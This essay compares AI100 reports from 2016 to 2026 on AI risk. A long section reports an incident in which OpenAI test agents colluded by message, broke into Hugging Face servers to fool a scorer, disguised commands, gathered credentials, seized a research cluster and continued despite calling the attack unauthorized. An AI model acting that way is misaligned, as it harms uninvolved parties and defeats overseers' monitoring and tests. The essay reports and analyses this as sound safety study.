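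The 2016 panel had made much the same forecast. It had also seen deep learning making "inroads" into language. The 2021 panel wrote in one annotation that advances in language since then were among AI's "most dramatic", and it repeated the older forecast in other annotations.

A little over fourteen months after the 2021 report came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3, and language models quickly became the most widely discussed form of AI. They improved mainly because developers made them larger and trained them further, and the hand-built components the panel had expected played a much smaller part. Some of the panel's criticisms held up well, including its warnings that language models often defied common sense, especially in long passages, and that it was hard to keep chatbots from behaving offensively. But the panel was wrong to treat the weaknesses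 of 2021 as a sign that the method had little room left to improve.

The mistake affects how much weight to give the panel's near-silence about distant dangers. If general-purpose learning was about to stall, control of highly capable systems could reasonably wait while researchers dealt with biased software. Otherwise, the panel had less time than it supposed, and two sentences on control were little space for a problem it had called increasingly concerning.

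## What the 2026 report says about risks once called science fiction

AI100's third panel had to explain a failed forecast as well as describe a technology. Its report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026 and is 127 pages long, about 50% longer than the 2021 report. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The "scaling era" is the panel's name for the past five years. In that time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice for a talk about the report, these systems went from research previews to daily use by a substantial share of the world's population.

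Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of twelve, five fewer than in 2016 or 2021. Its members include Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Russell, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, and Toby Walsh, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report*. Walsh had also sat on the 2021 panel, so at least one member was assessing a report he had helped write. Sonenberg and Walsh (2021) observed that two points define a line, so the second report showed the direction in which AI was taking society. The 2026 report shows a large departure from that trend, at least in what AI can do.

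The panel answered the twelve standing questions again, which let it compare developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. It also added two longer studies of particular topics and drew up twelve takeaways, which Smith (2026) listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

### The tenth takeaway

In the tenth item on its list, the panel writes that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and calls for ever more attention to existing ethical concerns.

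AI100's own authors had also seen such risks as science fiction. The 2016 panel contrasted real AI with the movies, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose capability "remains science fiction". The 2026 panel did not name anyone in its takeaway, but its wording reads like a correction of the programme's earlier tone.

The panel doesn't specify in the takeaway which risks it meant, though its other findings give a fair idea. It described cybersecurity as a major area for the abuse of AI, and also as a "possible area" in which powerful AI systems "might cause real-world harms". Abuse includes criminals using AI to break into a bank, while the second phrase refers to systems doing damage their operators did not ask for. The panel's evidence includes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI systems that nobody had told to attack it, according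 to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

The panel stated flatly that military AI had become a force in active conflicts and that synthetic media had ended an old assumption about evidence. It was more cautious about systems that cause harm by themselves, using the words "possible", "might" and "emerging". The panel seems to have regarded this class of risk as real but at an early stage.

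The takeaways don't answer the questions about loss of control in Horvitz's memo. None uses the terms "loss of control", "existential", "superintelligence" or "alignment", and none gives a probability. The panel had room to say more under the standing questions on general AI and on dangers, but most readers of a 127-page report will see only the list of takeaways. They will learn that some risks that once sounded fictional have become real, but not whether those risks could grow into a catastrophe.

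Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had been more specific nine months earlier. In a February interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The examples were early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a system's ability to recognise its own circumstances, such as being tested. These abilities would make a system hard to supervise, because developers rely on tests to find out what it will do. By November, AI100 and Bengio were describing the same change in similar words, whereas in 2016 the AI100 panel and the safety researchers had not agreed on whether the subject was serious.

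### Flattery and delegation

Two experiments that the panel cited bear on alignment, although neither involves a machine with unusual powers. Infobae described both.

In a study published in *Science* in 2026, people talked with an AI designed to agree with them. Afterwards they were less willing to resolve their conflicts with others and more convinced that they had been right. They also preferred the flattering answers. This preference is troubling for developers, who often train chatbots on users' ratings. A company that gave people the answers they rated highest would make them worse at getting along with others, while its ratings suggested that the product was improving.

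The other, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that when people could delegate a task to an AI by giving it only a general goal, such as making more money, the share who acted honestly fell from 95 per cent to as low as 12 per cent. Russell had warned about goals that leave out something people care about, and "make more money" leaves out honesty. In his examples the omission is a mistake, but here it may have been convenient, since a vague instruction lets a person profit from cheating without asking for it. Better technical methods for getting machines to follow human intentions would not solve that problem, because the person's intentions are part of it.

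The panel also warned about toys with AI and about chatbots that act as friends to children. These products simulate affection and, according to research the panel cited, often lack the necessary safeguards.

### Cyber attacks and war

The 2016 panel mentioned hackers mainly as a danger to connected cars, and the Standing Committee had excluded military uses from the panel's scope. The 2026 report has a separate takeaway on each subject.

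The panel wrote that AI systems had found serious security flaws in code, as Constantin reported. A company can fix a flaw that its own AI finds, but a criminal who finds it first can exploit it. Who benefits more depends partly on who has access to the best systems and on how quickly organisations install fixes, and hospitals and town councils tend to be slow.

The panel says military AI has gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to "a transformative force in active conflicts". According to *L’intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi*, the panel also found that militaries had already used algorithms to make targeting decisions for lethal weapons with no human directly involved. The article is a weak source for such a striking claim, since it appeared on the blog of Beppe Grillo, an Italian comedian who co-founded a political party. The word "directly" leaves open the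 possibility that an officer chose the area, the kind of target and the hours of operation, then let the software pick individual targets within those limits. Such a weapon doesn't fight for reasons of its own, as machines in films do, but nobody gets the chance to look at a particular target and refuse.

No AI100 panel made war one of its main findings until twelve years after Horvitz's memo. The subject changed a great deal in that time, but the programme gave it little attention.

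The panel wanted new international rules to protect human rights and humanitarian law, but it judged AI governance to be fragmented, with little consensus among states, and thought governments increasingly treated AI as a matter of national security. A government that sees AI as a source of military advantage has less reason to accept limits on it. According to the article on Grillo's blog, summits and declarations had brought limited progress towards legally binding commitments. The panel also found that a small number of American and Chinese actors control development at the frontier.

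### Harms with numbers attached

Much of the report still concerns present harms, as the 2021 report did, and the 2026 panel had better figures for some of them.

The 2021 report's evidence had been weakest on disinformation. The 2026 panel wrote that AI-generated images, audio and video had ended a century-old assumption that photographs and recordings can be trusted as evidence. Criminals clone voices for fraud and extortion, and people have used fake videos to try to influence elections. The panel cited the FBI's estimate that Americans lost almost $21 billion to online scams and crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, and attributed much of the increase to AI. It also reported that fake intimate images of people who had not consented grew by 1,600 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

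The FBI's total covers every kind of internet crime, so it does not by itself show how much of the increase is due to AI. A rise of 1,600 per cent is also easier to reach from a small starting number. The figures are still an advance on the 2021 report, and the people in those images are harmed whatever the percentage. The evidence on elections is weaker, because a campaign's use of a fake video shows an attempt to influence voters but not that any votes changed.

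In its notice, Stanford HAI called the evidence on jobs "contested". Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026, employment in this group was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed jobs. Infobae reported this alongside a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, which found no extra unemployment in such occupations but slower hiring of young people, and Danish research that found no effect on earnings or hours.

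These results are more compatible than they first appear. If firms stop hiring beginners but keep their current staff, employment among the young falls while existing workers notice little. Some people who are not hired may take other jobs or go back to college, so they would not count as unemployed. Anthropic sells the technology in question, so its finding of no extra unemployment needs independent confirmation, though it also reported slower hiring, which does not flatter the company.

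The 2021 panel had called fears of wide disruption premature, and the 2026 panel largely agreed about the economy as a whole. It wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". AI's economic impact did not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

### General-purpose tools

The 2016 panel found no general-purpose AI. In a statement about the 2026 report, Wooldridge said that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality".

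He was not announcing general AI. A tool is general-purpose if people can use it for many kinds of work, as they do with a spreadsheet or an electric motor, even if it doesn't match skilled people at most of that work. But the change matters for the 2016 report, which predicted slow, separate progress in each application. A single system that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions undermines that prediction even if it is worse than a good lawyer, programmer or doctor.

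The 2026 panel listed the creative industries, mathematics and software development as fields that AI was already transforming, though people had believed them beyond its reach. All three are mainly cognitive work that people do on a screen or on paper, so the 2016 panel's caution about home robots has little bearing on them. According to Grillo's blog, the 2026 panel also thought AI was cutting research tasks from years to months or weeks. It thought AI-assisted laboratories could be an ordinary part of science within a decade, which is closer to a forecast that later panels could check. It added that scientists would need new ways to verify what the machines produced.

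### Whether progress will continue

The panel credited the main advances of the past five years to scaling, which means building systems with ever more computing power and data. It wrote that scaling was reaching its limits because developers were running short of new, high-quality data and computing power for the largest models had become too expensive. The panel expected progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and inference-time compute, which means letting a trained model work longer on each question.

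Both earlier panels had also expected deep learning to run into limits. The limits were real, but the panels underestimated how much money and ingenuity companies would put into getting around them.

The forecast has better grounds this time. The panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms and was straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The chipmaker Nvidia accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. Spending at that level can't keep multiplying for long unless it brings in revenue, and if investors lose patience, the field could have another AI winter. But longer reasoning also uses computing power, so the shift the panel described moves some of the computing from training a model to running it, and companies will probably keep needing more chips.

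The headline on Constantin's article, that scaling was "running out of road", is stronger than the panel's takeaway. The panel described a shifting frontier, and its last takeaway allows for another five years of progress as fast as the previous five.

In the same takeaway, the panel called the pace since 2021 unprecedented and admitted that few people, even five years ago, had predicted where AI would be. In his talk at Stanford on 18 November, Wooldridge returned to the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The 2021 panel had seen the trend but expected it to stop soon.

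The panel warned that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it", and that if the pace holds, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much". This is more honest than the confident sentences of 2016, but it is a weak forecast because nobody will be able to show in 2031 that it was wrong.

### Three reports on danger

| Subject | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
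| Threats from AI itself | "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" | Losing control is becoming "more concerning" | "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" |
| War | Out of scope, despite "potentially destabilizing developments and deployments" | Machines that can spy and kill at scale are a visible danger | "a transformative force in active conflicts" |
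| Pace of progress | Gradual, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves" | "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end" | "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much" |
| The public | "fear and suspicion" would cause missteps | "less sanguine about open-mindedness" | "the public has had little say" |

Strictly speaking, the first and last entries in the top row do not contradict each other, because a risk can emerge without being an imminent threat to humankind, and the 2026 takeaway does not mention a threat to humankind. But the 2016 panel wanted to calm people who took films too seriously, whereas the 2026 panel wanted to alert people who still thought such risks existed only in films.

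The bottom row shows a steadier movement towards giving the public more say. The 2026 panel complained that AI was reshaping billions of lives with hardly any public involvement, and asked people to treat AI's course as a collective decision rather than as inevitable.

In a Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of the public. The 2026 panel also cited an experiment in which people who heard that AI replaces jobs took less part in politics. The 2016 panel had feared that alarm would push voters into rash demands. The experiment points to a different danger, that people who expect to lose out will stop making demands. But it concerned only jobs, and not all Americans are withdrawing from politics. In the week before the 2026 report came out, US voters rejected AI data centres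 in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Constantin's count.

### How people received it

In 2016 journalists focused on the report's sentence about a threat to humankind. Coverage in 2026 was more varied. Constantin led with the limits of scaling and poor returns on investment, Infobae with fake images and voices, and Grillo's blog with governments that cannot keep up. The 2026 report had no single sentence about humanity's fate for them to quote, though several of its findings were alarming.

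Iyad Rahwan, a panel member who studies how people and machines behave together, gave an interview to his employer, the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. The interview's headline, *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, is his summary of the findings. He discussed the rise of generative AI, the growing concentration of AI power and the challenges societies face around the world. Concentration of power also raises a concern about control, in this case that people will lose it to a few companies and states.

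"The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'", a *Financial Times* column of 18 November, took up the panel's call for collective choice and argued that society has to stay in the loop. Infobae's writer was less hopeful, and described the panel's call as the most political recommendation in the report and the one companies were least likely to heed.

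## Where the two sides parted, and the evidence since

By the end of 2026, there were ten years of surveys, forecasts and working AI systems against which to check the 2016 panel's claims about danger. The panel and the safety researchers had disagreed about whether to worry yet about a distant or uncertain technology, whether a machine needs aims of its own to be dangerous, and how public fear affects safety research. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first question, one striking case on the second, and not much on the third.

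### Whether general AI was too distant or impossible to matter

The panel studied AI in a city up to 2030. That scope could support its claim that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind, but not its claim that superhuman robots were probably not possible, because that claim also covers the years after 2030.

Russell's argument did not depend on when such machines might arrive, but the timing affects how many people should work on controlling them and how soon. Researchers had started collecting opinions about the timing before the panel met.

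Bostrom's survey with Vincent Müller, which Dafoe and Russell used against Etzioni, came out in short form in 2014. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Respondents put the chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. The survey drew 170 replies, including 29 from the hundred most cited researchers, a number that Dafoe and Russell had left out.

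AI Impacts has since helped run larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. Respondents estimate when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a demanding version of general AI. They also estimate how likely the long-run effect on humanity is to be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose reference list begins with the AI100 report. The 2023 figures and the comparison with 2022 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

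| Year of survey | Replies | Year by which respondents saw an even chance of such machines | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, while the median estimate of the danger stayed the same. Individual estimates varied widely. In 2023 the mean was 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Machine-learning researchers in a separate 2019 survey were less worried. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 2 per cent, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and among the 49 who had also replied in 2016, the expected date seemed to move later, from 2062 to 2076.

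In 2023, 68 per cent of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. The 2016 panel had contrasted people who approach AI with fear and people who approach it with an open mind, but many researchers evidently do both.

There are good reasons to distrust the dates. Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation completely by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two events ought to come close together, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. The date for occupations had been 2164 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 48 years earlier in a single year. People who answer like this have a general sense that such machines are possible and some decades away,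 but not a forecast like a meteorologist's. Researchers with strong views on the subject may also have been more willing to reply.

Even so, the 2016 figures cast some doubt on the panel's claim about imminence. In aggregate, the respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years. If the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent, multiplying the two gives a chance of about one in 200 that machines built by 2025 would lead to catastrophe. This estimate is crude, because the figures come from separate questions, but it is hard to call such a chance "no cause for concern" when everyone could die. The panel's defenders could reply that engineers estimate the risk of a dam bursting from measurements and the failures of other dams, whereas these researchers were guessing. Both arguments are fair, and they suggest that the panel should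 have called the near-term risk small and uncertain.

The claim about impossibility did much worse. A quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll had answered "never", and few other groups of experts have come even that close to the panel's view. The newest large forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a system that anyone can buy and that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

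The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same overall chance and a median of 2047. The 2050 date is often quoted without the condition that the event happens. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. That leaves a one in five chance that nobody will have built AGI by 2100, which is a large doubt but far from "probably not possible".

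AI has also progressed faster than these forecasters expected on at least one measure. One survey question used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The measure tracks how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80 per cent. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. Software tasks are only one kind of work, and the experts' own dates imply that nothing in 2026 met the institute's definition of AGI. But most of the progress they expected over eight months came within three weeks, so they may well be too cautious about later dates.

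The remaining argument is that a distant danger needs early work. Suppose that learning to control general AI takes 25 years. People who started in 2016 would finish in 2041, and the 2016 respondents put the chance that machines would outperform everyone before then at between 10 and 50 per cent. Even starting at once would have carried a real risk of finishing too late, and each year of waiting would have added to it. This conclusion depends on the 25-year figure, and nobody knows the true one. Someone who expects the problem to take three years can sensibly wait.

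The better objection to Russell was that early researchers might prepare for the wrong kind of machine. The history of *reward hacking*, in which a program earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, gives some evidence on this. About a decade ago, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to collect the same few targets over and over and did not finish the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the boat as an early case of the fault that helped to drive its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Those models write their own software and hold long written discussions, so the problem researchers saw in the boat program was still relevant to systems that have almost nothing in common with it.

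The warning did not lead to a solution, however. OpenAI still calls combating reward hacking "a constant effort", and one of the tools it now finds most effective is software that reads the models' written reasoning and flags signs of it. Nobody could have built that in 2016, because the models of the time did not reason in writing. Early work seems to have been much more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for preventing it. This supports a modest early effort, which is roughly what Russell asked for, and partly supports those who preferred to study systems that already existed.

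Russell's claim that such a machine is possible can be confirmed only by building one and refuted only by proving some physical limit, so decades of failure would weaken his case without refuting it. The claim about imminence is easier to check because 2030 is close. The institute's experts also gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI system would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. The next AI100 panel will be able to check both forecasts.

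### Whether a dangerous machine needs goals of its own

The panel was reassured that no machines had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", whereas Russell thought even an ordinary goal could make a machine dangerous if people specified it badly. For example, a company might give a delivery robot one point for every minute it saves. A route by road saves ten minutes and a route across a school playground saves twelve. People care about harm as well as time, but the score counts only minutes, so the robot would take the playground route however much harm it caused.

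The robot has no goal of hurting anyone, its goal ends with the delivery, and it cannot keep itself running. A weaker robot that could plan only along roads would have been safe, even if it were scored the same way. The better planner is more dangerous because it considers more routes, and some of them save time by sacrificing something the designers forgot to count. On this account, a machine becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow, even if its goals never change.

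The panel's defenders can reasonably answer that somebody would notice the robot in the playground, switch it off and correct the score. A badly designed robot is a hazard to one school, and it could threaten humankind only if it kept going when people tried to stop it, which is why the panel mentioned lasting, self-sustaining goals. Russell thought that any machine able to plan would have a reason to resist being switched off. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a very capable machine with an ordinary task would persist and resist on its own, or whether someone would have to build in that behavior.

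In July 2026 OpenAI ran into this question by accident. It was measuring how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The test used thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that each work through a task alone using a computer. Each agent was supposed to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

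Some of the stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and obtained some of its private data. On 20 July, a week after the agents' access to Hugging Face ended, OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

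Each agent had to find a secret code hidden in a program and submit it as proof that it had broken in. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything. They had also read about the test online, and they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the code. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results. A month before METR's findings came out, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary cause. The difference matters little to the argument about goals, because either way the agents were trying to pass a test.

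Much of this favours Russell. While pursuing a limited task that people had set them, the agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The agents' written reasoning also bears on Russell's argument with Rodney Brooks over whether a machine that understood the trouble it was causing would stop. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because the attack might lead to a solution.

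The agents also showed some sign of the resource-gathering that Bostrom had predicted. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. A few days after the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

Other facts favour the panel. The agents did not sustain themselves, because they ran on computers that OpenAI supplied, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. They also made little effort to escape human control. They worked hard at fooling the automatic scorer, and in about 7 per cent of the records that METR examined, an agent had disguised at least one command, usually as an obvious trial. But OpenAI reported little evidence in its technical report that they had tried to thwart human reviewers.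 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked on the investigation with METR and reached much the same view. In his summary of their work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A month before the incident, METR (2026) had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish them, but that it knew of none outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

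OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI has the most to gain from it, and safeguards help only if people leave them on.

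Some of what happened does not fit either side well. In Russell's simplest story, a machine maximises the score it was given, but some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. One paused because it thought an action would cause real harm, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Others read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. The agents were copies of a small number of models and had similar tasks, yet they behaved very differently. The written instructions were not badly specified, since each task specified which weakness to use. The fault lay in earlier training, when models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, which strengthened the habit. Designers who want to avoid Russell's problem therefore have to worry about everything that training rewards by accident, as well as the goal they write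 down.

The incident shows that the panel was wrong to treat lasting goals as a condition for danger. The agents' aims lasted for days at most, and they still broke into a company. But the incident does not show that a machine without lasting goals could threaten humankind, since OpenAI could end the runs and the agents did not resist. The panel may have been right that a catastrophe requires lasting goals, but too reassured by their absence. Its other assurance, that near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", looks weaker now. The harm was to a company's computers and private data, but nobody directed it.

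The evidence has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined one week of events. They had to use AI systems to read most of the records, and they described those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. An agent's written reasoning is a useful clue to why it acted, but may not fully explain it.

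Studying such cases deliberately would give better evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind and have independent researchers examine the worst ones, asking what "motives" the systems had and how training produced them. Researchers could also repeat the OpenAI test and change one thing at a time, such as giving the agents only solvable tasks or telling them exactly how the scorer works. If the break-ins stopped, an ordinary goal and an impossible task would explain them. Researchers could also leave the agents running after their tasks ended. If the agents kept stolen access with nothing left to solve, that would be closer to the lasting goals the panel described.

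### Whether fear gets in the way of safety work

The panel had warned that public fear would hinder work on safety, while safety researchers thought that concern brought people and money to the problem. Both views can be true of different kinds of fear, but the evidence for either is limited.

Alarm about AI over the past decade has mostly failed to slow it down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Russell, Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no leading company paused. The public has remained wary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 57.5 per cent of experts and about 70 per cent of superforecasters. AI has still advanced faster than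 most experts expected. This does not refute the panel's warning, because wariness is milder than the fear the panel had in mind, but it suggests that public feeling affects the industry much less than the panel assumed.

Concern about AI has meanwhile led to funding for a good deal of safety work. In January 2015, soon after he and Hawking had warned about AI, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping it beneficial. The institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams that summer. In 2023, the year of the open letter, the British government put £100 million into a task force that became its AI Safety Institute. Neither METR nor Redwood Research existed when the panel reported. Their investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, or about 7 per cent of the grant that launched Russell's centre in 2016. It's difficult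 to say how much of this money would have arrived without the alarm, since better AI systems would have attracted more safety research anyway, but these examples all go against the panel's prediction.

OpenAI's response to the July incident is the clearest case of alarm slowing AI development. The company paused one stage of training for the models it was preparing to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". During the same weeks it moved staff to security, safety and alignment, put more computing power into monitoring, and kept training and testing smaller systems to see how they behaved. The panel had written as if a slower field would also be a less safe one, but here safety work sped up while development slowed, at least for a while. The alarm in this case came from inside the company and concerned a specific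 failure, and a frightened legislature might have acted less precisely.

Similarly, the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 gave up some useful research during their moratorium. At the meeting they agreed on rules for containing the hazards, and then they resumed the work.

Driverless cars are a less comfortable case, which the panel partly foresaw. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. Alarm ended Cruise's useful work in the city, but regulators left the technology alone, and Waymo, a rival, continued to carry passengers there.

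The best support for the panel is a footnote in METR's report. The investigators wrote that their work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew publishing the findings might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. They admitted that this had affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This is close to what the panel meant by driving AI underground. In this case OpenAI did let the investigators in, invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand complete records, but nobody outside the industry knows how many incidents other companies have not disclosed.

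The same incident also shows the harm that too little alarm can do, which the panel did not discuss. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced the activity, including the improvised message board, to the test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. A little more suspicion in June would have helped safety and had almost no downside.

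The panel's prediction that fear would impede safety work looks wrong as a general rule, but plausible when companies are afraid of being blamed. A proper test would compare yearly counts of safety grants, papers and staff with polls of public concern, in countries where the two moved differently. It would also be useful to check whether companies report fewer incidents after a rival is criticised for reporting one. If they do, governments could reduce the harm by requiring every company to report, so that none would gain by staying quiet.
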